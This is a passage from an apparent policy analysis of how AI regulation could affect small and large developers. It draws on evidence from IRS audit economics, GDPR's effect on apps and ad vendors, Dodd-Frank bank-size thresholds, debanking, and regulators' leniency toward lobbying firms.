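A reviewer could test for commercial bias by removing each applicant's name and spending from a sample of past applications and deciding them again under the published criteria. If small firms did much better in the blind review than in the original decisions, the company would have to explain why. Refusals to competitors are too few for this method. In those cases, the reviewer could read the contract in confidence, check whether its protections address the stated danger, and find out whether a small company could get Astra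 on the same terms as SpaceX.

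## What tax, privacy and banking enforcement shows about size

AI controls are too new for anyone to have measured how they affect companies of different sizes. But tax, privacy and banking officials have chosen for decades between pursuing a few large targets and applying rules to everyone, and economists have measured some of the results.

### Cheap audits and valuable ones

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, gets far more money from auditing a rich person than a poor one. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) studied about 710,000 in-person audits of individual tax returns for 2010 to 2014. They combined employees' time logs with the agency's internal accounts, so their cost estimates include managers, buildings and computers. The table gives their averages, excluding any effect of the audits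 on the taxes people pay in later years.

| Taxpayer's income | Cost of an audit | Revenue from it | Revenue per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 5,218 dollars | 4,984 dollars | 0.96 dollars |
| 70th to 80th percentile | 5,221 dollars | 8,270 dollars | 1.58 dollars |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 6,863 dollars | 14,973 dollars | 2.18 dollars |
| Top 0.1% | 15,170 dollars | 95,491 dollars | 6.29 dollars |

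With $1 million, the IRS could audit about 190 people in the bottom half of the income distribution and lose a little money, or audit 66 people in the top 0.1% and collect $6.3 million. If Congress judged the IRS by the number of audits, the first choice would score almost three times as high.

Audits also make people pay more tax afterwards. Boning and colleagues measured this using audits that the IRS had assigned at random for research, and found that the extra payments over 14 years were worth 3.2 times the initial revenue. They also estimated that additional audits would cost less than the average one, because some overheads are fixed. An extra dollar spent on the bottom half would then bring in $1.31 at first, and in total

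$$1.31 \times (1 + 3.2) \approx 5.50 \text{ dollars}.$$

For people between the 90th and 99th percentiles, the total is nearly $13. The estimates are less certain for the top 1%, because the random audits included too few people in that group to measure their later payments precisely. The initial returns also come from audits of people the IRS already suspected, so auditing rich people at random would probably bring in less.

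In the same years, the IRS carried out 4.2 million audits by mail, about six for every in-person audit. Mail audits usually check a narrow question, often whether someone qualifies for the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, and they don't require a specialist auditor. An in-person audit of someone in the top 0.1% takes about 65 hours of an experienced employee's time. In 2019 the IRS commissioner, Charles Rettig, told Congress that mail audits were the most efficient use of available staff, and that auditing more rich people would require more money and more senior auditors.

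Budget cuts make this problem worse. *Doubling down on cuts to the IRS*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank that favours more enforcement, criticised the 2024 budget deal for accelerating a $10 billion cut to the agency's enforcement funds. Earlier cuts did not lead the IRS to concentrate on its most profitable cases. The share of returns it audited fell from 0.92% for 2010 to 0.56% for 2014. If it had dropped the least profitable audits first, average revenue per audit should have risen, but it barely changed. According to Boning and colleagues, the IRS instructs auditors in its guidelines to keep a balanced mix of cases and to consider more than revenue.

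An AI regulator could make the same choice if it had too few specialists and small cases were much easier to finish. Europe's rules create both easy and hard cases. An official can find a missing summary of training data by looking at a company's website, but checking a frontier model's safeguards takes experts and the developer's cooperation. The AI Office's letters to more than 30 companies about missing summaries resemble mail audits because the omissions are easy to check, although the office also sent requests to some of the strongest developers.

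The comparison with tax enforcement fails in one respect, because large cases are harder to find in tax than in AI. Wealthy taxpayers number in the hundreds of thousands and can hide income in companies and trusts, whereas the few American firms that build the most advanced AI systems are known to everyone in the field. A regulator that ignored these firms would have to explain why. If the law covered only them, an understaffed regulator also couldn't pursue small cases instead.

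### Fixed costs and a preference for big suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, makes few exemptions for small firms. It covers any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals then fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so at least some of the missing apps would have found users.

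Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google caused much of this decline. In December 2017, Google announced that it would remove outdated apps, the first clear-out on such a scale in its store's history. The number of apps dropped by more than 100,000 in one day, about eight weeks before the law took effect. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, and it had lost almost as many before it.

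Janßen and colleagues concluded that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the exits. But Apple's developers faced the same law, so the one-third figure is probably much too high. The same team's survey of 650 German developers is better evidence that the GDPR drove out some apps. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers who had gone out of business couldn't answer, so the survey may understate the damage.

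The GDPR helped, at least briefly, the large vendors that websites use to place advertisements, count visitors and host videos. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, browsing as if from France. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites had cut their use of vendors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration, a measure of how far a few firms dominate, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

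Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of the year, though advertising was still about 6% more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues can't say how much of the recovery was ordinary growth, because vendor use had been growing for years and they had no group of clearly unaffected websites to compare against. Websites may also have become less careful about complying when they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In 2021 it fined a newspaper's website, lefigaro.fr, €50,000. The French regulator aimed its largest fines at the largest companies, including Google, whose market share the law had temporarily raised.

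Two mechanisms could help large firms under such a law. The first is that part of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a firm of size $S$ pays a fixed cost $F$ plus $v$ for each unit of its size, compliance takes up a share

$$\frac{F}{S} + v,$$

which rises as the firm gets smaller. Banking has a clear example. Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026), in *The Weight of Compliance*, cite an industry survey in which measures against money laundering cost large banks 0.08% of their assets and small banks 0.83%.

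In AI, the fixed costs of compliance burden small developers only if the law covers them. A safety programme that costs $2 million a year would take 20% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $10 million, but 0.4% if it were $500 million, the threshold in the American state laws. That threshold spares small developers most of the fixed costs.

Second, customers may prefer a large supplier because they think it lowers their legal risk. A size threshold doesn't prevent this. A hospital might buy from a developer with published audits even if the law doesn't require its smaller competitor to have any. But buyers have less reason to avoid small AI companies than websites had to avoid small vendors under the GDPR. The GDPR made websites responsible for personal data they shared with vendors, while the American state laws put no such duty on a developer's ordinary customers.

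### Banks that stop just below $10 billion

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, American banks face much stricter supervision once their assets pass $10 billion. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, lists annual stress tests, examinations by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and a cap on the fees banks earn from card payments.

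*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) uses banks' sizes to estimate what the rules cost them. After 2010, unusually many banks had assets just below the $10 billion line where new rules begin. There was no such cluster before the Act, or around $20 billion and $40 billion, where no new rules begin. The more banks hold back from crossing the line, the more the rules must cost them. The paper estimates that cost at 0.41% of annual profits for a bank at the line. This is about $656,000 a year if the bank earns the average profit the paper reports, 1.6% of assets.

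A simple version of the bank's decision shows why few banks would hold back permanently for that amount. Suppose each extra dollar of assets earns the average profit, and a bank would grow to $A$ billion if there were no rules. It does better by stopping at $10 billion only if

$$A \times (1 - 0.0041) < 10, \quad \text{or} \quad A < 10.04.$$

A bank's last investments earn less than its average ones, so it gives up less by shrinking than it would if they all earned the same. More banks therefore have a reason to stop growing, but a bank that would otherwise reach $15 billion does not.

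Banks' own estimates of the rules' cost are usually much larger. Alvero and colleagues consider them inflated, since banks use them to lobby for relief. The researchers' method assumes that bank sizes would be distributed smoothly without the rules, but a different assumption about the distribution's shape gave similar results. After Congress relaxed many of the rules in 2018, the clusters shrank considerably, which supports the researchers' explanation.

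Most banks only delayed crossing the $10 billion line. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) compares banks near the line with other banks, before and after the Act. Those approaching $10 billion took in new deposits more slowly, then crossed the line by buying another bank. Of the 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. The purchases involved larger and riskier banks than usual, so the threshold seems to have changed how banks grew more than whether they did.

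It is less clear whether borrowers suffered. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds increased their lending more slowly. Ballew and colleagues found that the slowdown affected banks' investments in securities, and found no change in small-business loans.

The line has also created business for banks that stay below it. Financial technology companies work with smaller banks because those banks are exempt from the cap on card fees, according to the International Center for Law and Economics (2026), a policy group critical of such thresholds. The group says about 130 institutions are now above the line, up from about 80 when Congress set it, because the law doesn't adjust it for inflation. Europe's fixed compute threshold is similarly drawing in more companies.

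AI developers would stay below a compute threshold if they lost little by it. A company planning a training run of $1.05 \times 10^{26}$ operations could stop just below $10^{26}$ and lose very little performance. One planning $10^{27}$ would have to give up nine-tenths of its compute, which would defeat the purpose of the run. Bunching just below the threshold is therefore a problem mainly with middle-sized developers, and the leaders would still be covered. Companies are even less likely to limit their growth to stay under a revenue threshold, because few would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework.

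The arrangement between technology companies and small banks is more worrying for AI. A large company could avoid heavier duties by paying a small laboratory to train and release a model for it. The affiliate rule in the American state laws wouldn't count the large company's revenue, because the company would only be a customer. This would work only if the large company trusted the laboratory with its most valuable methods.

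Researchers could look for bunching in AI, as Alvero and colleagues did in banking, by checking whether unusually many models have training compute just below $10^{26}$ but not just below other round numbers. They would have only a few dozen models to count, and many developers keep their training compute secret.

### Customers who cost more to check than they bring in

American banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions, and some have responded by refusing whole groups of customers. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes a survey of 406 banks, including all 115 near the Mexican border. An estimated 80% of the border banks, give or take 11 percentage points, limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers drew closer attention from regulators. Over 70% had closed the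 accounts of small businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants, shops and used-car dealers.

These percentages count banks, so a bank that closed one restaurant's account counts the same as one that closed hundreds. Fewer than half the banks answered the survey. Many closures followed reports of suspicious activity, so some of the customers may have been criminals. But three of the 19 border banks GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of reports, between one and four. *Understanding Debanking*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, lists a transaction close to $10,000 as one of the most common reasons for a report, because it may look like an attempt to avoid the separate reporting rule for large cash transactions. A restaurant that happens to deposit $9,500 every Monday could lose its account this way.

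A bank doesn't need to think the restaurant is guilty. Suppose the account earns it $300 a year, and there is a one in 100,000 chance each year that the account leads to a $100 million fine. The expected fine is

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 1{,}000 \text{ dollars},$$

so the bank gains by closing the account. It would keep a corporation that carried the same risk but brought in $2 million a year. It could also investigate the restaurant, but only if that cost less than $300.

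Strictness towards small customers doesn't guarantee strictness towards serious criminals. *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, an article in Maryland Today, describes research that found many banks take extreme precautions while others ignore the rules. TD Bank, for example, agreed to pay $3 billion after letting money launderers use its accounts for years.

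The wider economic effects are mixed. Ağca and colleagues studied what happened after American officials tightened enforcement in 2012. They compared counties that the government had designated as centres of drug trafficking, where banks have more suspicious money to look for, with other counties. In the designated counties, small banks reduced their presence and large ones expanded, while the total number of branches stayed about the same. Large banks made 14% more small-business loans under one federal programme. Total lending in those counties didn't fall relative to the others, and the number of small businesses rose.

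That is good evidence that a rule can hurt small suppliers without hurting small customers overall. It doesn't show that the restaurants GAO described got their accounts back, since the new loans may have gone to other businesses. The comparison also can't detect harm that affected every county equally. *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, which Slutzky also worked on, reports a worse outcome in Colombia, where small firms that relied on affected banks lost investment, sales and jobs after a similar policy. The difference may depend on whether other lenders can replace the ones that withdraw.

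Cloud providers and AI companies could behave like these banks if they faced large fines for their customers' actions and couldn't check small customers cheaply. For training, cloud providers can check them cheaply, because billing records already rule out most small users. Banks can't rule out small customers this way, because even a small account can carry criminal money.

The resemblance is much closer when the danger comes from using a finished model. One ordinary account may be enough for a cyberattack, and a provider can't tell the user's intentions from the account's size or spending. An AI company that earns $20 a month from each subscriber has little money to investigate any of them. It can filter requests instead of closing accounts, but filtering couldn't satisfy the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, and Anthropic shut out all users. Officials who want to avoid this could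 promise not to punish providers that carry out specified checks in good faith, but they would have to accept that some dangerous customers will pass those checks.

### Enforcers with something to gain

Companies that lobby the American government seem to get away with fraud for longer. *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2011) combined companies' lobbying expenses from 1998 to 2004 with a sample of large corporate frauds that came to light in those years. Companies that lobbied avoided detection for 117 days longer on average than companies that didn't, and regulators were 38% less likely to be the ones who caught them.

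Regulators have a political reason to be cautious with companies that lobby Congress, because Congress controls their budgets. But these companies may also be better at hiding fraud, or have more complicated accounts. The sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. The study therefore supports the suspicion that political ties protect companies, but it doesn't show that any official held back because of them.

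Officials have sometimes admitted that a company's size makes them hesitate. In 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that the largest financial institutions were difficult to prosecute because criminal charges might harm the national or world economy. In late 2012, the government had settled money-laundering charges against HSBC for $1.9 billion, or 8.7% of the bank's pre-tax profit for the previous year, and HSBC stayed in business. A month before that settlement, regulators had revoked the charter of First Bank of Delaware, a regional bank, for failing to prevent money laundering. The two banks' offences may have differed too much for a fair comparison.

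Enforcers don't always follow the government's financial interest. The government would have collected more if the IRS had shifted audits towards the rich, yet the agency cut audits at all income levels by similar proportions. One likely reason is that the money goes to the Treasury, as the duty on Nvidia's chips does, and an auditor who brings in $95,000 keeps none of it. A financial interest should matter more when the decision-maker receives the benefit, as an AI company does when it decides whether to supply a competitor.

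Political influence could protect an AI developer, as it may have protected the companies Yu and Yu studied, but only if officials depend on people the developer can influence and outsiders can't see the violation. Large developers already lobby, and much of what the safety laws cover happens inside their offices. But they are famous, so journalists and rivals watch them closely, which makes some violations harder to hide. Fame can also make them political targets, and lobbying records would have been a poor predictor of Anthropic's treatment in 2026.
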